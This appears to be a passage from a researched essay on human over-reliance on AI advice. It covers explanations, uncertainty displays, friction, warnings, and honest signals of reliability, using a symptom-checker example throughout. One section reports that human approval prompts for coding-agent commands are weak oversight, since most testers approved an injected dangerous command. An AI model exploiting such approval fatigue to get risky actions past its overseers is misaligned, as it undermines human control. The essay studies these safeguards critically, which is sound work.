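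A few explanations contained contradictions that showed the answer was wrong. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so a reader could see that the real share was about half. Participants followed fewer of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as Fok and Weld's argument would predict. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations did so, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have affected the result.

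If people seldom click on links, a designer can put the evidence on the same page as the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues did this in *Show me the evidence* (2026), with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents they could click to open. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third received neither. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

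They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. This difference of about 38 percentage points is much larger than any in the experiment with Theta, and slightly larger than the 34.5 points among the people who received money and feedback in the puzzle experiments. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Explanations did affect how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that received explanations. (Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this experiment, so its results are not independent confirmation.)

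Warren and colleagues credit the evidence with helping people judge the AI. This is plausible, but every participant could open the evidence, so the experiment had no comparison group without it. The option to "do more research" may also explain part of the result. Participants could choose it without having found an error, and it took no extra effort because they never had to do the research. Choosing it was closer to saying "I don't know" than to overruling the AI, so the experiment may have shown mainly that people will postpone a decision when given that option.

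The researchers had also selected the documents, removed the names of their sources and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess how good each source was, and took statistics as a sign of credibility. Because real search results can include bad statistics, a symptom checker that shows medical evidence would also need to show where that evidence came from and whether it applies to the patient.

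### Stated uncertainty

A system could tell people when it is likely to be wrong instead of leaving them to search for errors. In a 2024 experiment led by Kim, beginning an answer with "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance, according to Warren and colleagues. Kim and colleagues describe the wider research as mixed, with some ways of expressing uncertainty helping people and others not.

Unless a warning appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, it will only make people less willing to follow any advice. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers selected equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts at both high and low levels of certainty, so the displayed percentage was unrelated to whether a verdict was correct. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. It was reasonable to respond to the percentage this way,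 but doing so could not help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

Explaining the uncertainty did not help either. The explanations listed passages in the evidence that supported or contradicted the claim, and showed how each affected the AI's certainty. Some participants used them to decide when to be suspicious, while others found them contradictory and confusing. A patient might have the same difficulty if an app showed her that one of her symptoms made a heart attack more likely and another made it less likely, but not what she should do.

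Chatbots may also misjudge their own certainty. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that collected data over two years and found overconfidence in successive versions of several chatbots. Before displaying a model's confidence, a company therefore has to compare it with the model's accuracy, and repeat the comparison after each update.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's answer is right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were right more often when they felt more confident. But on average, they were no less confident on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong than on puzzles where it was right.

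### When the system is more accurate than the user

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong at least half the time. This helps researchers study how people respond to errors, but a company would be unlikely to release a product that unreliable. A person who catches some errors can improve on a poor system, but the same skill may make her decisions worse when the system is very good.

Shaw and Nave's participants were most selective when they received money and feedback. They rejected 42.3% of wrong answers and 7.8% of right ones. Suppose that users kept these rates as the system improved:

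| Accuracy of the AI | Wrong answers rejected per 1,000 answers | Right answers rejected per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 212 | 39 |
| 90% | 42 | 70 |
| 99% | 4 | 77 |

Once the AI is right more than about 84% of the time, these users reject more right answers than wrong ones, because there are so many more right answers to reject. Similarly, when a danger is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Above that 84% threshold, users who cared only about being right as often as possible would do better to follow the AI every time, even on the generous assumption that they find the right answer whenever they reject a wrong one. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy.

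That changes if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, rejecting answers at these rates would be worthwhile if it did at least 18 times as much harm. Advice to stay at home with chest pain might meet that condition, but advice on a rash probably would not.

The best screen also depends on the system's accuracy. If people kept responding as they did to Theta and the AI were right half the time, they would get about 53% of answers right with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If the AI were right 90% of the time, explanations alone would do better, 72% against 69%, because they persuade people to agree more often. Both figures are below the 90% people would get by always following the AI. A company could therefore improve its users' results with persuasive explanations that did nothing to help them recognize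 errors.

Fok and Weld doubt that a person provides meaningful oversight in such a case, and ask whether the AI should operate alone. This matters especially to organizations that use human review as a safeguard. If a hospital requires a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis and she approves nearly all the wrong ones, her approval adds little protection. The hospital may need to test the system more thoroughly, or send her only the cases where her review is likely to help.

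Users may also become worse at catching errors as the errors become rarer. Some mistakes, such as explanations that contradict themselves, will disappear because they were easy to notice, and the remaining ones could surprise people. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the film questions on three newer models, the models often answered correctly, but all three failed the question about the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Someone who had first tested a model on a few of the other questions might have had more confidence in it by the time she asked about the vehicle.

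Frequent use of AI may also weaken people's own skills. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI could become worse at diagnosis without it. Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study that raises the same concern about detecting fake news.

Checkable answers largely avoid the problem in the table. A person who checks an AI's solution to a maze by tracing the path can reject wrong answers without mistakenly rejecting right ones, so every error she catches is a gain. But checking takes time. At 30 seconds per answer, she would spend more than eight hours checking 1,000 answers to find the ten errors made by an AI that is right 99% of the time. That may be worthwhile for medical advice but not for film trivia.

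The woman with chest pain can't check the medical judgement in this way, but she can check some of the facts behind it. Before giving its advice, the app could show her what it has recorded, for example that the pain began after she lifted a box and that she is not short of breath. If she is short of breath, she can correct the record without knowing anything about hearts.

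## When friction and induced scepticism are justified

Showing a patient the facts behind an AI's advice helps only if she reads them, and a frightened patient may skip straight to the advice. A designer could hide the advice until she has confirmed each fact. Researchers call this friction, meaning a deliberate step, delay or restriction that makes it harder to accept an output without thinking. Friction takes time and often irritates people, so a designer needs a good reason to add it.

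### How friction is meant to work

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing functions to AI from medicine, where they include checklists, pauses before settling on a diagnosis, and requirements to rule out an alternative first. These functions rest on the theory that people make most decisions by quick rules of thumb and reason carefully only when something prompts them to. If so, people who use an AI will usually follow or ignore its answers based on their general opinion of the system, rather than weigh each one, unless something interrupts them as they decide.

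A symptom checker could interrupt the woman with chest pain by asking how urgent she thinks her case is before it gives its own view. She could then compare her answer with the app's, and might wonder why they differ if they do. The app could also make her wait for the advice, which gives her time to form an opinion. Or it could show the advice only when she presses a button, because people sometimes resist unsolicited advice and may read advice more carefully when they have asked for it.

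A confirmation step comes later, when the system is about to act. Before sending her details to a clinic, for example, the app would describe the action and ask her to approve it. A warning that the app makes mistakes hardly slows her down, but is meant to make her more sceptical of whatever she reads next.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted, but no gain overall

Buçinca and her co-authors tested three of these designs before chatbots were in wide use. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and suggested replacements, with a short explanation of each. In the forcing designs, participants either answered before they saw the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. In the ordinary designs,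 the suggestion appeared at once. Some participants had no AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% with the ordinary ones. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it. But people who answered the same questions without AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

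Across all questions, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since they did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, and the averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. The forcing designs seem to have made people more doubtful of good suggestions as well as bad ones.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also reported slightly less trust in the AI and less desire to use the system often, though neither difference was statistically significant. People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A company that chose designs by user ratings could therefore easily discard the ones that protect users best.

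The benefits were also uneven. When the suggestions were wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work raised their success on the full task from 2% to 11%. The others went from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did get better at finding the ingredient.

Later research has not settled whether such measures work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed studies of many kinds of intervention. Among these, seven found that reliance became more appropriate, five found that it became less appropriate, and six found no clear effect.

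### When a pause is worth its cost

The 100-case example helps to explain the mixed results. The user and the AI disagree in 30 of the cases, 12 of which carry a warning flag. The AI is right in 4 of the flagged disagreements and 16 of the other 18, and the user is right in the rest. As before, she ignores the flag and follows the AI in a random 80% of disagreements, for a score of 78. Now suppose that when the interface makes her pause, she follows the AI only half the time, again at random.

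| Where the pause appears | Correct answers in the 12 flagged disagreements | Correct answers in the other 18 | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4.8 | 13.2 | 78.0 |
| In flagged disagreements | 6.0 | 13.2 | 79.2 |
| In all disagreements | 6.0 | 9.0 | 75.0 |

The same pause helps in one place and does harm in another. The general rule is:

Change in score = fall in the rate of following × (cases only the user gets right − cases only the AI gets right)

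In the flagged cases, this is 0.3 × (8 − 4), a gain of 1.2 answers. In all 30 cases, it is 0.3 × (10 − 20), a loss of 3 answers.

Friction that only lowers reliance therefore raises the score only if the user is right more often than the AI when they disagree, which depends on the AI's error rate. After the bad update in the earlier example, the AI was right in 10 of the 30 disagreements, and a pause on all 30 would have raised the score from 62 to 65.

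When a system is good, designers have to target friction at the cases where it is weak. If the flag marked 12 disagreements at random, the AI would be right in about 8 of them, and the pause would lose 1.2 correct answers rather than gain any. Srinivasan and Thomason instead paused users only when their trust was very high.

High stakes can justify friction that lowers the score. In the 30 disagreements, the AI alone is right twice as often as the user alone. If following wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, pausing the user in all 30 reduces total harm. In the 18 cases without a flag, following wrong advice would have to do more than eight times as much harm. If missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, a symptom checker could reasonably slow down anyone with chest pain whom it advises to stay at home. It should not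 slow down someone it advises to call an ambulance, because delaying or deciding not to go could be dangerous.

The pauses also take time. In the flagged cases, the user sits through 12 pauses to gain 1.2 correct answers, or ten pauses for each extra correct answer. At 30 seconds a pause, that is five minutes. In practice it would take longer, because the app cannot detect when she disagrees unless she answers first, so it would also stop her in some cases where she agrees. If it flagged 14 of those, each extra correct answer would take nearly 11 minutes. That delay is well worth it for advice about chest pain but far too long for a restaurant recommendation.

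These sums assume that the pause makes the user doubt right and wrong advice equally. If she instead followed wrong advice half the time and right advice 80% of the time, as before, she would score 81 without any flag. To get that result, a designer has to give her something useful to do with the extra time.

### Warnings and general distrust

A standing warning takes almost no time to read and costs a company almost nothing to add. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested one with 400 people, who answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw a chatbot's advice, which was often wrong, and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know the full context. A second group saw the chatbot's less certain words highlighted,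 a third saw its reasoning without the final answer, and a control group saw the plain advice.

On the logic questions, only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed. No measure improved it on the jars, and none significantly changed how well people did on either task. Highlighting and withholding the answer both led people to reject more wrong advice on the logic questions, but people also seemed to follow less of the right advice (a difference that could be chance). Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures mostly reduce reliance on advice, whether it is right or wrong.

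The main objection to inducing scepticism is that it can make people doubt good advice as well as bad. A woman who learns only that "AI makes mistakes" can't tell which advice to doubt, so she may doubt all of it and ignore a good symptom checker's advice to go to hospital. Doubting everything did Bo's participants relatively little harm only because half the advice they received on the logic questions was wrong.

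General distrust is still the correct response to a bad system, and a company that knows its product is unreliable should say so plainly or withdraw it. For a better product, the company can warn about the specific weakness. "This app often misses heart attacks in younger women" would give a younger woman with chest pain a reason to doubt the app's reassurance, without affecting what anyone does about a rash. Bo and her co-authors similarly suggest showing warnings only when errors are especially likely. Making a general warning more prominent may achieve little, though the evidence is thin. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated how much disclaimers had influenced them, and placement made no significant difference to their ratings.

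### Permission prompts and habituation

People also get used to warnings. Bo's participants saw the warning only four times, and the researchers doubt its effect would last in a product people use every day.

AI coding agents give some idea of what happens when approval prompts are repeated. They run commands on the user's computer, and a bad command can delete her work or publish her passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long required the user's approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts, and 62% have at some point switched the prompts off or stopped them for a type of command.

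Most commands are safe and people should approve them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. About 86% approved it. The rate was about 83% early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the rise over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

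The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often, and only when the user has something to decide. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it put to them, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. This shows that people will use an approval step to refuse, but not that they read plans more carefully for danger, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

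Suppose 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous. A user who has to approve all 10,000, and comes to refuse only 5% of the dangerous ones, will stop half a dangerous command on average. Now suppose a filter lets most commands through and sends her only 100 for approval, including 9 dangerous ones. If she refuses 17% of those 9, as the testers did early on, she will stop about 1.5. That is three times as many with a hundredth of the prompts, but more than eight dangerous commands still get through. Approval prompts are a weak safeguard even when they are rare, so a designer who can block a dangerous action or make it reversible should do that first.

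### Making people think about the task

Users can click or wait without thinking, so some designers have tried to make them contribute more. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six chatbot designs that put an obstacle in every exchange. They asked 24 people to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power, using each of the six designs, an ordinary chatbot and no AI. Participants rated how strongly each paragraph felt like their own. Later they tried to recall what they had written and to pick out their own sentences from a set that included close paraphrases.

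| Design | What the user had to do | Rise in ownership rating (2.0 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot) | Better recall? | Better recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 1.9 | Yes | No |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before the chatbot replied | 1.0 | No | No |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.0 | Yes | No |
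| Timer Lockout | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Elenchus | Respond to questions from a chatbot that gave no answers | 2.3 | Yes | Yes |

All six designs increased the sense of ownership, but they also increased workload and time. A paragraph took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than six with Think Multiplier. On average, every design took longer than writing without AI. People who wrote alone also felt the most ownership and remembered their paragraphs best, so someone who cared only about ownership and memory would have done better to write without AI.

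The designs that improved both kinds of memory left participants to put the answer together themselves. With Less is More, one participant asked the chatbot for a thesis, then a claim, an explanation and some evidence. User Echo required participants to give an opinion first, but the chatbot could then write a finished paragraph for them to copy, which may be why this design did not improve memory.

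Other obstacles mostly led people to look for workarounds. One participant padded his prompts with repeated letters to reach the 20-word minimum, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. With the timer and the four keys, some people concentrated on getting the text back instead of on their argument. Chen and Gero conclude that friction works best when the effort goes into interpreting an answer, formulating it or putting it together. However, they did not test whether anyone noticed wrong information, and people can remember a paragraph well and feel that it is theirs without noticing a mistake in it.

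*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) measured over-reliance in 214 participants who did writing tasks with an AI that first set out a plan and then produced a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered none. The assumption questions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both kinds gave no further benefit and may have made things worse. Yet users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is another sign that their ratings are a poor guide to which friction works.

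A symptom checker could show the woman with chest pain a single line to check an assumption: "This advice assumes that you are not short of breath. Is that right?" A 30-second wait would not help her resolve her uncertainty.

### Friction as a way of keeping skills

People may lose something by following an AI even when it is right. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with photographs were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right verdict, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had already removed any items the chatbot got wrong, so following it was almost always sensible.

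Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone after the conversations, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, and nearly all of the decline was in spotting fakes.

If this decline reflected a lasting loss of skill, accuracy should also have fallen at the start of each session, before participants used the chatbot. It did fall by 6.8 points, but that could be chance. Participants may instead have been tired after the conversations, or still inclined to wait for the chatbot's verdict. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom could explain some of the decline. Rani and colleagues have shown that people learned little from a month of help from a persuasive chatbot, and the results give some reason to fear that it made them worse.

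This fear applies to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it supports a different use of friction. In the same study, people tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions. The researchers compared many conversational strategies, so this pattern needs confirmation, but Chen and Gero similarly found that people remembered better with a chatbot that only asked questions.

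The argument that friction preserves skill is strongest where a person will need the skill later. A doctor who has to check an AI's diagnoses must still be able to make them herself. Her hospital could have her diagnose some cases without AI each week, instead of slowing her down on every case. A woman who consults a symptom checker twice a year has no diagnostic skill to preserve, and she should not have to work through a lesson when she has chest pain.

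### Paternalism

Some of Chen and Gero's participants resented the obstacles. One thought the timer's only use was "to frustrate" the user. Another already knew what he wanted to argue and needed supporting information, but the chatbot kept asking him questions. An adult who asks for an answer can fairly object when a designer withholds it for her own good, especially since the delay takes up her time.

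One reply is to make friction optional. Several participants wanted to switch between questions and direct answers, and in July 2025 OpenAI added an optional study mode to ChatGPT that takes users through problems step by step. This suits students, since someone who turns on such a mode has decided to learn. Optional friction works less well as protection against error, because people are poor at judging when they need it. Buçinca's participants preferred systems that misled them, and 18 of Rani's 67 participants became more convinced over the month that the chatbot was teaching them, while the group's unaided accuracy did not improve.

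The objection is also much weaker when someone else would suffer from the mistake. When a hospital makes a doctor record her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, it is protecting her patient, just as a bank is protecting the applicant when it makes a loan officer check a refusal. Professionals already accept many such rules. They can still complain that a particular rule wastes time, and their employer should have evidence that it prevents errors.

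When the risk falls on the user herself, a designer can leave the friction on by default, explain it and let her skip it. The explanation has to be true. Participants in Buçinca's waiting condition saw the message "AI is processing the image", but the AI was simulated and the delay was meant to make them think. A company that did this to its customers would be deceiving them. It could instead ask them to take a moment to form their own view.

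Even a required question can leave the woman with chest pain free to decide what to do. The app could withhold advice to stay at home until she says whether she is short of breath, but she could still call an ambulance, phone a nurse or close the app without answering.

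## How an interface can signal reliability honestly

A question about breathlessness lets the woman with chest pain check the facts her symptom checker is using, but not how well the app interprets them. To judge that, she depends on what its maker chooses to show her, and the maker of a poor app has a strong incentive to show her the same things as the maker of a good one.

### How cues reach the user

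Liao and Sundar described this process in a framework called MATCH, which stands for the model behind the app, the affordances through which users encounter it, the trustworthiness cues those affordances provide, and the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that users apply to interpret the cues.

Whether the underlying model deserves trust depends on its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is how well it does its job, including for different groups of people. Benevolence is whether its makers built it to serve the user. Integrity is whether it reaches its answers in a suitable way. The user has to judge all three from the app's answers, any information about how it works (such as accuracy figures and documentation), and the features she uses (such as a chat window or privacy settings).

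She can weigh these cues carefully if she has the knowledge and the motivation. Otherwise she will fall back on rules of thumb, such as "experts approved it" or "computers don't make mistakes". Another is that an app must be good if it agrees with her. If she mistook her pain for a pulled muscle, she would trust the app most when it repeated her mistake. Liao and Sundar suggest showing several possible diagnoses and how uncertain the app is about them. They don't want designers to fight every rule of thumb, since nobody can examine everything. For instance, people tend to hold on to their first impression, so an app could show its performance record when they sign up.

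### Three conditions for a warranted cue

Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if its maker uses it truthfully, if it is relevant to the model's ability, benevolence or integrity, and if it leads the intended users to well-calibrated judgements. Designers can test calibration as Jacovi and colleagues proposed, by altering the model and measuring users' judgements again. Because such tests take substantial resources, Liao and Sundar offer a shortcut. A cue will probably pass if its users can and will examine it carefully, or if it does not trigger a rule of thumb with little basis.

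They apply the conditions to HealthChecker, an imaginary symptom checker, and two imaginary users. Eric is an ordinary patient who likes new technology and needs a diagnosis a few times a year. Jessie is his doctor, an expert in medicine who is cautious about AI. Liao and Sundar assume that HealthChecker's makers are truthful, so the ratings concern only relevance and calibration:

| Cue | Relevant to the model? | Likely to calibrate the patient's judgement? | Likely to calibrate the doctor's judgement? |
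|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure | Yes | Medium | Medium |
| Explanation of the diagnosis | Yes | Low | High |
| Visual polish | No | Not rated | Not rated |
| Certificate from the company's review board | Yes, indirectly | High | High |

The accuracy figure gets a middling rating because neither user works with such figures, so both would have to guess whether 85% is good for an app of this kind. Liao and Sundar suggest telling users what range is acceptable, though a company that sets the range itself can always choose one that includes its own score.

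The explanation lists the symptoms that most influenced the diagnosis. It could improve Jessie's judgement, because she can compare those symptoms with what she knows about the disease. Eric cannot make that comparison and may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, so his judgement could get worse.

People notice visual polish, even though it is not a relevant cue for either user. In a survey of 2,500 people by Fogg, which Liao and Sundar cite, people mentioned a website's look more often than any other feature when judging whether to trust it. Liao and Sundar suggest making such features less prominent for new users, or reminding people that the design came from a template. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that AI-written text also gains credibility from appearing inside search engines and email programs that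 people already trust.

The certificate's rating is too high. Jessie might read the documentation behind it, but Eric would rely on the rule that authorities know best, which Liao and Sundar consider well founded here. But the authority is the company's own review board, which checks matters such as fairness and privacy, so its certificate gives Eric little reason to think the app is good at diagnosis.

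All these ratings are educated guesses about a hypothetical app, and Liao and Sundar advise design teams to watch real users instead. MATCH also covers only what people think of a system, so a cue that meets all three conditions might still not change what they do.

### A conversational manner as a cue

Chatbots talk as if to one particular person, a cue that older symptom checkers lacked. In *Chat but Verify*, Mengqi Liao and Sundar (2026) tested the effect of this cue on 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. (Sundar also worked on MATCH, but with a different Liao.) Each participant sent the assistant one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a highly conversational or a plainer style.

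People found the false answers more credible in the conversational style. These answers included a claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. *Chat but Verify* attributes the effect to a weakening of what it calls the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines work mechanically and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. An earlier summary of the same experiment attributed it to a feeling of social presence, so the explanation is less certain than the effect.

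The experiment also varied how people could check the answer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second had to click a button, which checked the answer against evidence, before continuing. A third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had neither feature. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

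Every answer in this experiment was false, so we can't tell whether the button would also have made people doubt true ones. In *The Decision to Verify*, by contrast, 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right about half of them, and could look up anything they liked. Those with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with a neutral one. Whether people checked depended more on their existing attitudes than on the answer, and some checked everything while others checked nothing. Participants earned ten pence per question, right or wrong, so they had little incentive to check. Still, an optional button may mostly help people who are already careful.

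In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared chatbots with a static encyclopedia and also found that people judged information more credible when it was presented as conversation. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, people could still tell true health information from false overall, although the conversational format made the false information more believable. Warmth does not always change decisions, as the approval experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* showed. But a friendly tone costs a company almost nothing, and a model can sound just as friendly when it is wrong.

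The checking button is also a cue that people may trust for poor reasons. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 291 Americans' trust in human and automated fact-checkers. Their trust depended on how far the interface evoked favourable beliefs about machines. A company could exploit those beliefs with a "Verify" button that approves every answer.

### What an expensive cue can prove

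Users cannot tell whether a company is being truthful, because a false accuracy figure looks the same as a true one. Liao and Sundar therefore want the AI industry to prefer expensive cues, meaning cues that a company must invest in to present believably. They borrow the idea from theories of animal signals, in which a display is reliable evidence of some quality if animals that lack the quality cannot bear the burden of producing it. In their example, an accuracy figure takes little investment, while a certificate, thorough documentation or customizable settings take more.

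This definition leaves out an essential part of the original idea, that the display must cost the weak animal more than it is worth. To see why this matters, suppose that some developers have a sound system and others an unsound one, and that users rely only on systems that carry a certain signal. Let *b* be what a developer gains when users rely on its system. The signal costs a sound developer *c*ₛ and an unsound one *c*ᵤ. The sound developer gains *b* − *c*ₛ by sending the signal and nothing otherwise, so it will send it if *c*ₛ is less than *b*. The unsound developer would gain *b* − *c*ᵤ, so it will stay silent if *c*ᵤ is more than *b*. The signal separates the two when both are true:

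*c*ₛ < *b* < *c*ᵤ

Users are then right to rely on the signal, and neither developer has a reason to change what it does. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) uses the same condition for the unsound sender, which is that imitating the signal must cost it at least as much as it would gain.

Suppose the benefit of being relied on is 5:

| Signal | Cost to a sound developer | Cost to an unsound developer | Who gains by sending it? |
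|---|---|---|---|
| Polished design | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Lavish design | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| Strict audit | 2 | 10 | Only the sound developer |
| Lenient audit | 2 | 4 | Both |

The strict audit would leave the sound developer 3 better off and the unsound one 5 worse off, so only the sound developer buys it. The polished design leaves both 4 better off, so both buy it and users can't tell which developer is sound. Raising the design's price doesn't help if both developers still pay the same amount, because both will buy it below 5 and neither will above 5.

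An audit can cost the developer of an unsound system more than the developer of a sound one, because the unsound system is likely to fail and need more attempts. Suppose each attempt costs 2, a sound system always passes, and an unsound one passes one time in five. The developer of the unsound system would need five attempts on average, costing 10 in total. If a lenient auditor passed unsound systems half the time, two attempts would usually be enough, and the certificate would be worth buying at a cost of 4. The strict audit is informative because it fails unsound systems more often, not because each attempt costs more.

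The condition can also fail when companies differ in wealth. A large company with millions of users might gain 20 from being relied on, so it would pay 10 to get an unsound app through the strict audit. A small company with a sound app might gain only 1.5, so it would not pay 2. A patient who followed the certificate would then choose the worse app. Liao and Sundar partly concede this, warning that expensive cues could push out smaller companies and calling for a more nuanced account of how expense relates to a company's resources and gains. They present the problem mainly as unfairness to small firms, but a cue that only rich companies can afford also misleads users, because it indicates the company's wealth rather than the app's reliability.

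A regulator could pay the fee for small developers, but an unsound developer could then keep trying at no cost until it passed. The regulator would have to limit the number of attempts or publish the failures.

### When expensive signals become cheap

AI can also make a signal that once took effort easy to produce. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a professor who writes recommendation letters for strong and typical students. A strong letter takes effort, so an employer gives it some attention. When an AI assistant reduces that effort from 4 units to 1, the probability that the employer considers the letter falls from two-thirds to one-sixth. This leaves the professor worse off, because he has no way to promise that he won't use the assistant.

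In 2022, Liao and Sundar listed comprehensive documentation among the cues that take a lot of effort to produce. But a language model can now write fifty fluent pages about an app's safety in minutes. Running the tests that those pages ought to describe still takes work, so a patient or an auditor should look for test results rather than length.

An honest signal can also be easy to send from the start. A company that publishes its error rate and lets anyone test the app on new cases loses little by being honest but risks exposure if it lies. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) considers how easily a developer can fake a signal, and places test results and expert testimony among the signals less closely tied to trustworthiness.

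Without such a check, good developers cannot distinguish themselves by what they claim. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) analyses AI agents that advertise their abilities to one another, but the reasoning also applies to apps. If half of all symptom checkers are right 90% of the time, half are right 60% of the time, and all of them claim 90%, a sensible user can only treat each one as 75% reliable. She will therefore rely too little on the good ones and too much on the bad ones. The paper finds that honest claims can be distinguished from exaggerated ones exactly when keeping up an exaggeration loses the exaggerator more than it gains.

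### Warranties, insurance and penalties

A warranty creates that difference in cost without an auditor, because the company with more failures pays more. Suppose a symptom checker's maker promises $1,000 to any user its advice harms, and gains $5 from each user who relies on the app. If a sound app harms 2 users in 1,000 and an unsound one harms 10, the promise costs $2 per user for the sound app and $10 for the unsound one, so only the sound app's maker can afford it.

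But harmed users must notice the harm, connect it with the advice and make a claim. If only a quarter of them do, the costs fall to $0.50 and $2.50 per user, and both companies can afford the promise. The payment would have to rise to about $4,000 to restore the original difference. The warranty is weakest where a wrong answer does most harm, because a woman who stays at home with a heart attack may not survive to claim, and a start-up facing many claims may go bankrupt.

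With insurance, a third party has money at stake. An insurer that examined both apps would charge the unsound one more, so the premium would be a useful signal. An insurer that couldn't tell them apart would have to charge every company the same. If there were equal numbers of sound and unsound apps, it would need $6 per user to break even, which is more than either company gains. The public usually learns only that a policy exists, not its price, limits or exclusions.

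In December 2025, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by the start-up Doctronic renews repeat prescriptions. According to *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026), Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and the company says this holds the AI to the same legal standard as a doctor.

The value of that insurance to a patient depends on whether the company would be liable, and nobody knows yet. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says the courts have not settled the question, mostly because nobody has brought it to them. The chair of Utah's medical licensing board, speaking for himself, raised the same question in Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). A policy against claims that courts might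 never allow costs an insurer little, whatever the quality of the system, so an insurer's willingness to write one is weak evidence that the AI is safe.

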